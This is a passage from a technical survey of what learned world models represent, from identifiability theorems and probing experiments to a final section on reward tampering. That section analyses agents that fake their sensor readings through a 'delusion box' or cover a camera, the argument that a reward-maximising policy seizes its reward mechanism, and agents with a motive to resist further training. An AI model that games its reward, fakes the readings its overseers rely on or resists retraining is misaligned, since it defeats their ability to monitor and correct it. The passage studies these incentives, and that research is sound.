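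The other condition is that actions still vary in every direction when the state is held fixed. For example, suppose the next state is s′ = 0.5s + 0.3a plus noise, where s is the current state and a is the action, and the data come from an agent that always chooses a = s. The average next state in these data is 0.8s, so a model that predicts 0.8s from the state alone and one that predicts 0.8a from the action alone both fit perfectly. If the agent then tries a = −s, the true average is 0.2s, but the first model predicts 0.8s and the second predicts −0.8s.

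A little randomness in the actions satisfies the theorem but may not be enough in practice. If the random part of the agent's actions has a standard deviation of 0.1, a model can have an excess error of 0.01 on its training data and an error of 1 on actions with a standard deviation of 1. In experiments, models trained without such randomness predicted well for the actions in their data and badly for others, and a planner that used them often ended up far from where the models predicted.

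### Why goal-directed data cause trouble

An agent that is good at a task tends to violate both sets of assumptions. It spends most of its time in a few useful states, so the hidden variables are far from Gaussian, and it chooses nearly the same action each time it is in a given state.

Klindt and colleagues measured the effect with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained encoders on images of the arm, using joint angles drawn either from the Gaussian process in the theorem or from 10,000 episodes of a trained agent. With the Gaussian data, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the internal state. With the agent's data, it never explained more than half. The internal state still contained much of the information about the angles, but in a distorted form. At the best spacing between images, a linear decoder applied to the state explained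 80% of the variance in one angle and 78% in the other.

The experiment can't show which assumption was responsible. The agent's data were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and angles wrap around at the joints' limits. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk, which is reasonable for a simulated arm but may be expensive or dangerous for a real one.

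### Learning a bisimulation

The JEPA theorems describe models that keep everything in the readings. This is often more than an agent needs, and it can use up space in the internal state. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes VIBES, a method that aims to keep only what affects rewards. It trains the internal state to predict the reward and the state's own next value, and never reconstructs the image.

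VIBES tests whether the state is sufficient by comparing two predictors of the next internal state. One receives only the current internal state and the action, while the other, the adversary, also receives the full history. If the adversary predicts better, the state is missing information from the history that helps predict the next state, and training adjusts the encoder to close the gap. The reward term prevents the state from collapsing to a constant. Freed and colleagues prove that if the gap closes completely and the state predicts rewards as well as the history does, then histories with the same internal state are bisimilar. Unlike belief bisimulation, this relation has no separate condition on observations, so the state need not predict them.

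A state that stored the entire history would also satisfy this objective. The pressure to discard comes from a separate part of the design, which adds fixed noise to an internal state of limited size. The theory doesn't cover this part, so the evidence for what VIBES discards comes from experiments:

- In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of photographs of rooms, Freed and colleagues looked up the most similar internal states from other episodes. Only 8% came from the same room, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, a model that reconstructs images. Chance would give about 1%.
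- In the Reacher task, VIBES grouped together positions that differed only by turning the arm and its target by the same angle. The absolute angles don't affect the reward, so the state could drop them.

On six control tasks with moving backgrounds and changing colours, VIBES averaged 701, against 277 for DreamerV3 and 606 for VIBES without the adversary. However, the state suits only one reward, and information discarded for one task may be essential for another.

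### Models inside agents that reach goals

An agent can also depend on facts about transitions without having a separate part that predicts them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then moving to another on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent is sufficiently capable if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

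The method uses choices between two bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to move east from one square succeed with probability 0.9, and someone wants to learn this number from the robot's behaviour. They give it the goal of making 50 attempts and succeeding either at most k times or more than k times, and the robot's first action commits it to one option. If k is 44, "more than 44" is the better bet and wins with probability 0.62. If k is 45, "at most 45" is better and wins with probability 0.57. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 44 to 45, which shows that the success rate is about 45 in 50. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly lower or higher k, where the two bets are nearly even.

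The estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty attempts require 101 sub-goals. For P = 0.9, the error is then at most 0.042 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often. For P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable without having an accurate estimate of how likely a rare theft is.

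Richens and colleagues show that the goals must extend beyond the next step, because an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. In tests on a random world with 20 states, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agent learned longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. The theorem shows that the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, contains information about these probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

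### World states or observations?

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the environment's whole state, so in their theorem a transition between states is also a transition between observations. They leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

The answer depends on whether the agent's goals are about pictures or about the diamond. The three stories about what the thief does behind the cover give the same predictions about pictures under every plan. An agent that is perfect at goals about pictures under one story is therefore perfect under all three, and no one could discover the true story from its choices. (The original theorem wouldn't apply to the vault anyway, since a stolen diamond can't return.) The chance of achieving a goal about the diamond does depend on the story, so an agent that reliably made the best choices between bets on a covered diamond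 would have to encode how thieves behave behind the cover. But the theorem assumes that the agent is competent, and training on pictures alone couldn't have made it competent at those bets.

Later work extends the theorem to hidden states. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav consider worlds that return to a starting condition, so that someone can recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal for enough goals must encode a model of how observations follow one another. This is a predictive model in the sense of Littman and colleagues, and it can leave out a covered diamond. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to partially observable worlds and to agents that choose at random.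 The proof for random agents requires a failure rate δ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough.

### What the values of many goals reveal

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn only values. Values for a single goal may not determine the transitions. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent. If the action is worth 0.5, it could lead to the middle room every time, or to each of the other two half the time. A second goal, for which only the middle room has any value, distinguishes these cases, because the action then has value only if it can lead to that room.

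In general, let M be a matrix with one row for each goal and one column for each possible next state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The transition probabilities P(s, a) and the action values Q(s, a) then satisfy

M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

This has a unique solution if no column of M is a weighted sum of the others, the same kind of condition that decides whether predictions determine beliefs. A world with random transitions generally requires as many goals as states. If each action can lead to only N known states, N − 1 suitable goals are enough, and in a finite deterministic world almost any single reward function is enough. With one reward, value prediction was the weakest condition in the hierarchy of Ni and colleagues, but the values for a rich enough set of rewards determine all the transitions.

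Letcher and colleagues extract the transitions by adjusting a candidate model until it agrees with the agent's values. They trained an agent to move the tip of the Reacher arm to four positions. The agent's values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at new tasks, including reaching a given joint speed, even though the agent's training goals were all positions.

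In another task, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to control a car on a hill, one on positions and the other on speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with different aims can learn similar models. It also means the two models share most of their errors, which may come from the training or extraction method. In all their theorems and experiments, the agent has access to the full state, so the results don't show whether values would reveal anything hidden from the sensors.

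### What each objective keeps

The table assumes perfect training and, where a row mentions them, the conditions of the relevant theorem.

| Objective | What the model must keep | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Predict observations, with a recurrent state | Everything that affects the probability of any future observation | Anything that no available action can reveal, such as a covered diamond |
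| Predict its own next state, with no other task or constraint | Nothing | Everything, by collapse |
| Predict its own next state and the reward | Every difference that affects present or later rewards | Backgrounds, absolute angles and anything else without an effect on reward |
| Predict the optimal values for one reward | The present value of each action | How those values will change, and the reward itself |
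| LeJEPA, with Gaussian variables that the readings determine | All the hidden variables, up to a rotation | Which direction in the state stands for which variable |
| LeJEPA with actions, under the same conditions and with varied actions | The hidden variables and the average effect of each action | The effects of actions that the data never vary, if the last condition fails |
| Reach many long goals in a fully visible world | Transition probabilities, within an error bound | The probabilities of rare transitions |
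| Predict the values for many rewards in a fully visible world | All transition probabilities, if the rewards are varied enough | Differences between transitions that give the same values for every reward, if they are not |

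## What have tests of trained models found?

To find out what a particular network has learned, and not just what perfect training would guarantee, researchers have to test it. They mostly use three methods:

- Probing: they train a second, usually much smaller model to read a fact about the world from the network's internal state.
- Intervention: they change the internal state and check whether the predictions change to match.
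- Rollouts: they let the network predict its own internal state many steps ahead, and compare the result with the state it computes from the readings that actually arrive.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the owner of the vault always covers the camera on the first step. The correct probability that the diamond is still there then depends only on how many steps have passed. A transformer usually receives the position of each reading along with the reading, so a probe trained on the correct probabilities could compute them from the position even if nothing in the network represented the diamond. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that if probes can recover several different descriptions of the world from the same internal state, probing can't show which of them the network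 relies on.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In the relabelled model of the vault, for example, a linear probe would miss the diamond, because no single threshold on a weighted sum of the bits c and e separates the cases where they differ from the cases where they match.

Changing a network's internal state can show that the network uses information a probe has found. For example, changing the part of the state that a probe reads as "covered" should change the forecast for the next look. But this works only for information that affects the network's outputs. While the cover is in place, the correct forecast is 0.9 whether or not the diamond is there, so no change to a picture predictor's state could show that it uses information about whether the diamond is there.

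### Three world models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider developed a rollout test from their two conditions for a faithful model. Their score, latent rollout consistency, measures whether the internal state changes as the world does. The network encodes the start of an episode and then predicts H steps ahead, receiving the recorded actions but no further readings. If ẑ is the predicted internal state, z is the one it computes from the real readings, and z̄ is the average of z over all episodes, then

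LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² ÷ Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where the sums run over episodes. A faithful model scores 100% at every H. A score of 0 means that the prediction is no better than the average, and scores can be negative.

The rollout score compares the network only with itself, so a network that fails to represent part of the world can still score well if it predicts the rest. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to recover the true state, but probes can miss problems that the rollout score detects. When the researchers gave a planner perfect transitions but a slightly noisy encoder, probes still recovered the state and the reward could stay high, but the rollout score collapsed because the encoder's errors grew at each step.

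They tested three well-known models:

- DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that it then trains its policy on imagined sequences of internal states.
- TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing images.
- LeWM is a JEPA that learns from recorded actions and readings without rewards. A separate planner then uses its predictions to search for actions that lead to a goal.

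The tasks were deliberately simple. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a pole upright and balance it. In CartPole, it must do the same by pushing a cart, and in Reacher, it must move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Three to six numbers describe the state in each task. Some networks received these numbers, including the velocities, while others received only images. The table below shows the CartPole results after ten steps, or a fifth of a second. The second figure in each cell is a probe's error on velocities, as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

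| Input | DreamerV3: score, velocity error | TD-MPC2: score, velocity error | LeWM: score, velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2, 2.3 | 97.4, 1.2 | 100.0, 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8, 9.5 | 29.6, 11.5 | 96.7, 10.2 |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9, 8.1 | 80.8, 1.9 | 99.6, 1.3 |
| One image | not tested | 27.7, 130.6 | 79.4, 130.4 |
| One image and true velocities | not tested | 79.5, 1.8 | 99.3, 1.3 |

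Networks that received images predicted worse but did not always earn less reward. The clearest case is TD-MPC2 with one image and the true velocities. Its prediction score after 30 steps was only 5%, compared with 83% with the true state, yet it earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 it earned with the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of such agents may hold predictive information that compensates for bad rollouts.

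LeWM has no policy or value network, so it needs good rollouts to get any reward. On CartPole, its reward was 757 from true states but only 151 from images, even though its ten-step score from images was 96.7%. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so small errors have time to grow.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This fits the results for the networks that received images, but LeWM with true states solved CartPole and scored 99.9% after 30 steps. The test may also be somewhat unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. It uses episodes of random actions, while these two learned from their own policies' behaviour, so many of the test situations may have been unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain their poor results, though, because versions of the same models that received true states did well on the same episodes.

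### Velocities and scrambled readings

Across the three tasks, probes recovered positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. A single image does not show velocity, and with only one image, the velocity error on CartPole was about 130%, worse than the control.

To test how much the missing velocities mattered, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new networks that received the true velocities with each image. During testing, the networks received them only at the start of a rollout. TD-MPC2's score rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. The paper's text reports no effect on DreamerV3, although its table shows the score falling from 63.8% to 37.9%. LeWM's reward stayed below 200, so the missing velocities explain only part of the performance gap between using images and using true states.

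The table also shows a weakness of the rollout score. LeWM scored 79.4% with one image, although a probe could not recover velocities from its internal state. LeWM had to predict only what it encoded, and positions change little in a fifth of a second.

In another experiment, the networks received the true state of CartPole passed through up to three layers of a fixed, reversible scrambling function. LeWM solved the task only with no layers or one. By the paper's description, the function is linear with one layer and nonlinear with two or more, so LeWM failed whenever the readings were a nonlinear function of the state, as images always are. The identifiability theorem for LeJEPA allows any reversible function, so the difficulty seems to lie in training or in the theorem's other assumptions.

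Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that a successful agent must have an accurate model. They don't claim that all such models fail in these ways, and they leave open what happens in worlds that are random, partly hidden or much larger.

In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) examine the kind of error that builds up in long rollouts. They argue that world models tend to continue a motion from its present course and speed, without modelling the forces that change it. When friction changed in their tests, the imagined motion matched a simple formula for continuing this way about as closely as before, but the policy's reward collapsed.

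### Training on longer predictions

Better training removes some of these failures. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) makes two main changes to a network of the LeWM type. During training, the network predicts 10 to 40 steps ahead instead of one, and it predicts how fast its internal state is changing instead of the next state. The paper tests two ways of preventing collapse, LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint and a contrastive objective that requires the network's prediction to be closer to the true later state than to other states. All the networks in this comparison received images. The middle columns are averages over the three tasks, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

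| Model | Rollout score after 1 second (%) | Agreement between training runs (%) | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3 | 43.4 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5 | 87.5 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0 | 99.5 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 96.1 | 96.9 | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7 | 95.5 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

A network with about 300,000 parameters predicted much better than networks with 5 to 18 million, and it earned high rewards on two of the tasks without learning from them. Most of the gain came from longer predictions. With the Gaussian constraint, predicting 20 steps instead of one raised the one-second score from 59% to 90% on Pendulum and from 0% to 86% on CartPole.

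The agreement column shows how well a linear function plus a constant maps the internal states of one training run to those of another. LeWM's runs agree almost perfectly, but their one-second predictions are worthless, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a network has learned the world's dynamics correctly.

Models of this type have not yet solved CartPole from images. With the Gaussian constraint, world2vec reached a rollout score of 89% on CartPole, but a nonlinear probe recovered only 39% of the variance in the true state. The network predicted its internal state well, but that state left out much of the information about the world. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the images with scrambled true states, both versions of world2vec solved the task, even with five layers of scrambling.

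### Belief states in transformers

In a world with randomness, a belief state takes the place of the exact state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers that had learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models.

Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol has its own rule for moving the point. Because these rules are applied repeatedly, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

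Shai and colleagues fitted a linear function from the transformer's residual stream to the correct beliefs. The residual stream is the list of numbers (64 here) that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training and held up when they fitted the function on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so the fit wasn't simply a result of having many numbers to choose from.

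A transformer doesn't obviously need to store a belief, because it processes the earlier symbols again at each step and has to predict only one symbol at a time. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An ideal observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained 31%. The network therefore kept information about symbols beyond the next one, although no single layer contained all of it. Training seems to favour representing beliefs linearly, but prediction doesn't require it, since a transformer built by hand predicts this process perfectly without doing so.

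Shai and colleagues did not test how the network computes the beliefs or whether it uses them. Later work has partly answered both questions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that only the final layer matches the correct beliefs for Mess3. At an earlier stage, which contains a different fractal, the network adds up contributions from past symbols, with weights that shrink with distance and hardly depend on what the symbols are. It seems to reach the right belief without applying Bayes' rule one symbol at a time.

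Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether a network uses the beliefs it represents. They trained a transformer on the signals that two simulated agents sent each other, and used a probe to find a separate belief about each agent in its residual stream. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This moved the forecast about 98% of the way to the correct forecast for the new pair of beliefs. The network therefore does use these beliefs for this process, but the method did not work well for every process they tried.

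Separate beliefs also save space. Suppose two agents each have three hidden states, and one agent sends one of three signals, which the other receives on the next step. A joint belief about both agents' states and the signal needs 26 numbers, while two separate beliefs need 10.

### A hidden variable in ordinary text

These experiments use artificial languages with a handful of symbols. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its internal state in one of eight unrelated directions. At each token (a word or part of a word), the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on about 100 million of these tokens and probed it for the probability of each direction.

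The probe explained 49% of the variance in the correct beliefs. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A second transformer, used as a control, was trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, so there was no ring to learn. On the same test documents, a probe of this transformer explained 41% of the variance. Most of the 49% therefore comes from recognising the current direction from the text, and only the difference of 8 points is evidence that the first network had learned how the hidden variable moves.

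A different test gave stronger evidence for the ring. Jerpelea averaged the network's internal states for each direction, using only text from before the first change of direction, so that traces of the previous direction could not create a false ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange the eight directions on a ring, the true one fitted the averages best. It did not stand out in either of two control networks.

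### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Much of the interest in probing sequence models for a "world model" comes from work on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and reported in 2023 that a nonlinear probe could recover what was on each square. When they edited the internal state to change a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if it classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by whether they were black or white.

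More recent work has made the Othello result look weaker. According to Vafa and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues found that an Othello network uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb, instead of one coherent model of the board. Vafa and colleagues study how a trained network learns new tasks. If the network has learned to represent the board, it should easily learn other tasks that depend only on the board.

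Researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small sample of these labels. They then checked whether a network gave the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and different answers for lists that lead to different boards. Each check produced a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had already learned Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second. One that started from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. The two scores have to be read together, since erratic answers can produce a high score on the second check. But learning the game lowered the second score for all five kinds of network they tested.

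The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one. Some of these networks were recurrent, and their running state has to distinguish boards that will allow different moves later. The test therefore seems to measure the information a network readily uses for a new task, which can be less than it contains.

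In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planets' positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Kepler could also predict orbits, using geometric patterns that Newton later explained with a law of force. The researchers then trained the model further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets, but it predicted forces poorly. A program that searched for formulas to fit these predictions found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

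One objection is that the orbits may not have contained enough information for the transformer to work out the force. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit shows very little about that mass because gravity accelerates light and heavy planets almost equally. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five laws leave out distance, since the transformer received every planet's position.

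Another objection is that the further tasks favoured Newton's variables. In a broader version of the test, the network had to learn linear functions of masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that stored the shape of the orbit and the planet's place on it might have the same information, yet these functions could still be hard for it to learn. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the transformer did not organise its information as Newton did, but weaker evidence about what information it had. Vafa and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

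### A model of the data or of its source?

Representing the beliefs for Mess3 does not show that a network has identified the machine that produced its data. The network received only the symbols, and Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models produce the same sequences. They expect a network to represent beliefs about the smallest of these models, whichever one the experimenter used.

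Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on processes that no finite hidden Markov model can produce. Like Jaeger's probability clock, these processes still have short linear descriptions, and one of them, the Moon process, needs only three numbers. Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network learned these descriptions about as well as they learned Mess3. For each process, similarities between the correct predictive states explained at least 99% of the variance in similarities between the networks' representations. For the processes without a finite hidden Markov model, the beliefs of an approximate model with finitely many states explained only 36–56%. "Quantum" and "post-quantum" in the title refer to the mathematics of the descriptions, and both the data and the networks came from ordinary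 computers.

This suggests that the networks represent the predictive state of Littman and colleagues, and that this state looks like a belief about hidden states only when the smallest linear description of the data is a hidden Markov model. The geometry therefore directly reflects the data, and it also reflects the source if the data determine the source's hidden states except for their labels.

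The same caution applies to the two agents in the experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, who prove that any process with two streams of signals can be described as two agents responding to each other. The network's separate beliefs about two agents therefore show only that this description was convenient for it, not that two agents produced the data.

In the vault with only "look" and "cover", suppose one researcher simulates all four hidden states, and another uses the three-state version with a single "covered" state. Both would generate the same data and so train the same network. The second researcher would probe for three beliefs and would probably find them. The first would also probe for how the belief in "covered" divides between "in" and "out", which the network would not need for its predictions. The second might then report that the network had learned the true state of the world,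 while the first might report that it had not learned to track the diamond.

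## Does valuing the modelled world remove the motive to fake sensors?

An agent that earns reward for what its sensors show may do better by changing the sensors than by changing the world. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. The world produces a reading oₑ, and the agent receives

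o = d(oₑ)

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first d passes every reading on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that outputs anything at all. The cover in the vault is a limited delusion box, since it can only make the camera show a diamond.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents with unlimited computing power that have explored enough to suspect the box exists. The agents differ only in what they value:

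- A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each reading, and can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), because a world without a box could at best pay 1 per step. The agent therefore uses the box once P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, that means a probability above two thirds.
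- A goal-seeking agent earns a single payment when its readings first meet some test, and the payment halves with each step it takes. If meeting the test honestly takes five steps and faking the readings takes two, the box is worth using once P exceeds one eighth.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it guesses its next reading correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
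- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Readings that it wrote itself tell it nothing about the world behind the box, so it does not keep using the box.

The vault gives an example of the third case. If the diamond is certainly in the vault and the camera is clear, the best guess about the next picture is right with probability 0.74. After the action "cover", that probability is 0.9. An agent that values accurate predictions would therefore cover the camera, even if it gets no reward for diamonds.

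Ring and Orseau describe these results as arguments rather than proofs. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning version to behave in much the same way. A knowledge-seeking agent would be of limited use to the vault's owner, because it might learn as much from a theft as from a diamond that stays where it is.

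A reward-seeking agent can fake only its reward and keep receiving its other readings, which are useful if something in the environment might alter its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case of this kind, the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its program intact. The faked reward stays at 1 as long as the program runs, so the agent has nothing else to gain.

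### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard replied in 2012 that an agent need not value its readings at all. It can learn a model of the environment and value what the model describes. Let q be the most probable model given the history h, and let z be a possible history of the model's hidden states. The utility of h is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

The function u_q scores each hidden history, and the sum weights each score by that history's probability. If u_q is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the probability that the diamond is in the vault.

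In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent tries to predict the bit one step ahead and earns a utility of 1 when it is right. It can observe the bit, but it can also overwrite its own reading, which makes the reading useless as evidence. An agent that observes the bit knows the next value on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.875. An agent that keeps overwriting its reading averages 0.5. Because utility depends on the bit in the model and not on the reading, faking the reading lowers the agent's utility by making its predictions worse.

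Hibbard gives two examples rather than a general proof, and in both the agent does better by knowing more. The vault is different because the agent can't do anything about the thief. Suppose the diamond starts in the vault, the camera starts clear, and the agent will receive five pictures. If each picture of the diamond gives a reward of 1, the agent's expected total is 2.65 if it only looks and 4.5 if it covers the camera at once. In both cases, the expected number of steps with the diamond still present is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410 + 0.328, or 2.69. An agent that values the diamond therefore neither gains nor loses by covering the camera. It would have a reason to keep the camera clear only if it could use the pictures, for example by calling a guard when the vault looked empty. Hibbard makes a related point about deterministic worlds, where an agent that has learned an accurate model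 no longer needs to observe.

An agent might also rewrite its own utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would judge the change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau drop the second assumption in their argument about survival.

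### The causal path from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give a more general analysis in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with a reward function, the program that turns readings into reward. The agent can change the program itself, or it can change the information the program receives, which they call RF-input tampering.

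The first kind is possible because the reward function runs on a physical computer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the usual theory of reinforcement learning places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores the reward is inside it. The paper repeats an argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that the policy with the highest long-term expected reward therefore seizes control of the reward mechanism. An agent that covers a camera leaves the mechanism unchanged but gives it misleading input.

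To define RF-input tampering, Everitt and colleagues write the reading as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where S contains the features of the world that matter for the task and Θ describes how those features relate to the reading. An agent tampers if it moves Θ outside the range its designers intended. Some changes to Θ are harmless, such as turning a camera to look elsewhere. The definition has to concern the task's features, because a picture in front of the lens leaves the camera's relation to the whole world unchanged. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

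Everitt and colleagues then draw the causes and effects as a diagram and look for this path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

In the vault, covering the camera changes the picture, which changes the agent's reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal, meaning a motive to influence something as a means to reward, only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee the motive, which also depends on the actual values, here 4.5 against 2.65.

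The agent also has a reason not to tamper with its sensors, because it uses their readings to choose later actions and could earn less reward if it blinded itself. This reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, because the agent can then fake the reward function's readings and rely on its own.

### Rewarding histories and beliefs

One remedy makes the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if a deterministic policy can reliably do the task, some reward function of this kind avoids the problem. The function rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy. They admit that this is of little practical use, because anyone who could write such a function could program the policy directly. A history-based reward function for the vault is easy to write, since it can reward diamond pictures only as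 long as the history contains no "cover". But this works because the owner knows every action that fools the camera.

The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, so observations affect the reward only by informing that state. Everitt and colleagues use "belief state" broadly, to include the internal state of a neural network that summarises the history.

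Even with correct beliefs, the form of the reward matters. The table gives expected totals over the same five steps in the vault.

| Reward on each step | Only look | Cover at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a diamond picture | 2.65 | 4.50 |
| The agent's belief that the diamond is in | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| 1 if that belief is above 0.5 | 2.55 | 3.00 |
| 1 if that belief is above 0.9 | 2.32 | 0 |

A reward equal to the belief removes the motive to cover the camera, because correct beliefs match the true probabilities on average, whatever the agent can see. Rewarding the agent only when its belief exceeds 0.5 brings the motive back. With the camera covered, the belief falls through 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51 before dropping below 0.5, so the agent is sure of three rewards. A clear camera might show an empty vault before then. If the threshold is 0.9, the agent needs a clear camera, because a covered one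 can never supply enough evidence. Everitt and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a reward function need only give reward when it is clear that the agent has completed the task.

Belief-based rewards also raise the question of what happens when the agent's predictive model changes. Everitt and colleagues compare two designs:

- One design plans for the fact that a changed model may lead to different choices later. Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, and so to resist further training.
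- The other plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. Such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future model.

Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The second design solves RF-input tampering only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering them. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward.

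### A predictor may have no reason to track the task

A reward function can't use information that is missing from the belief state it evaluates. Everitt and colleagues note that a model trained to predict future observations needs to represent progress on the task in its belief state only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

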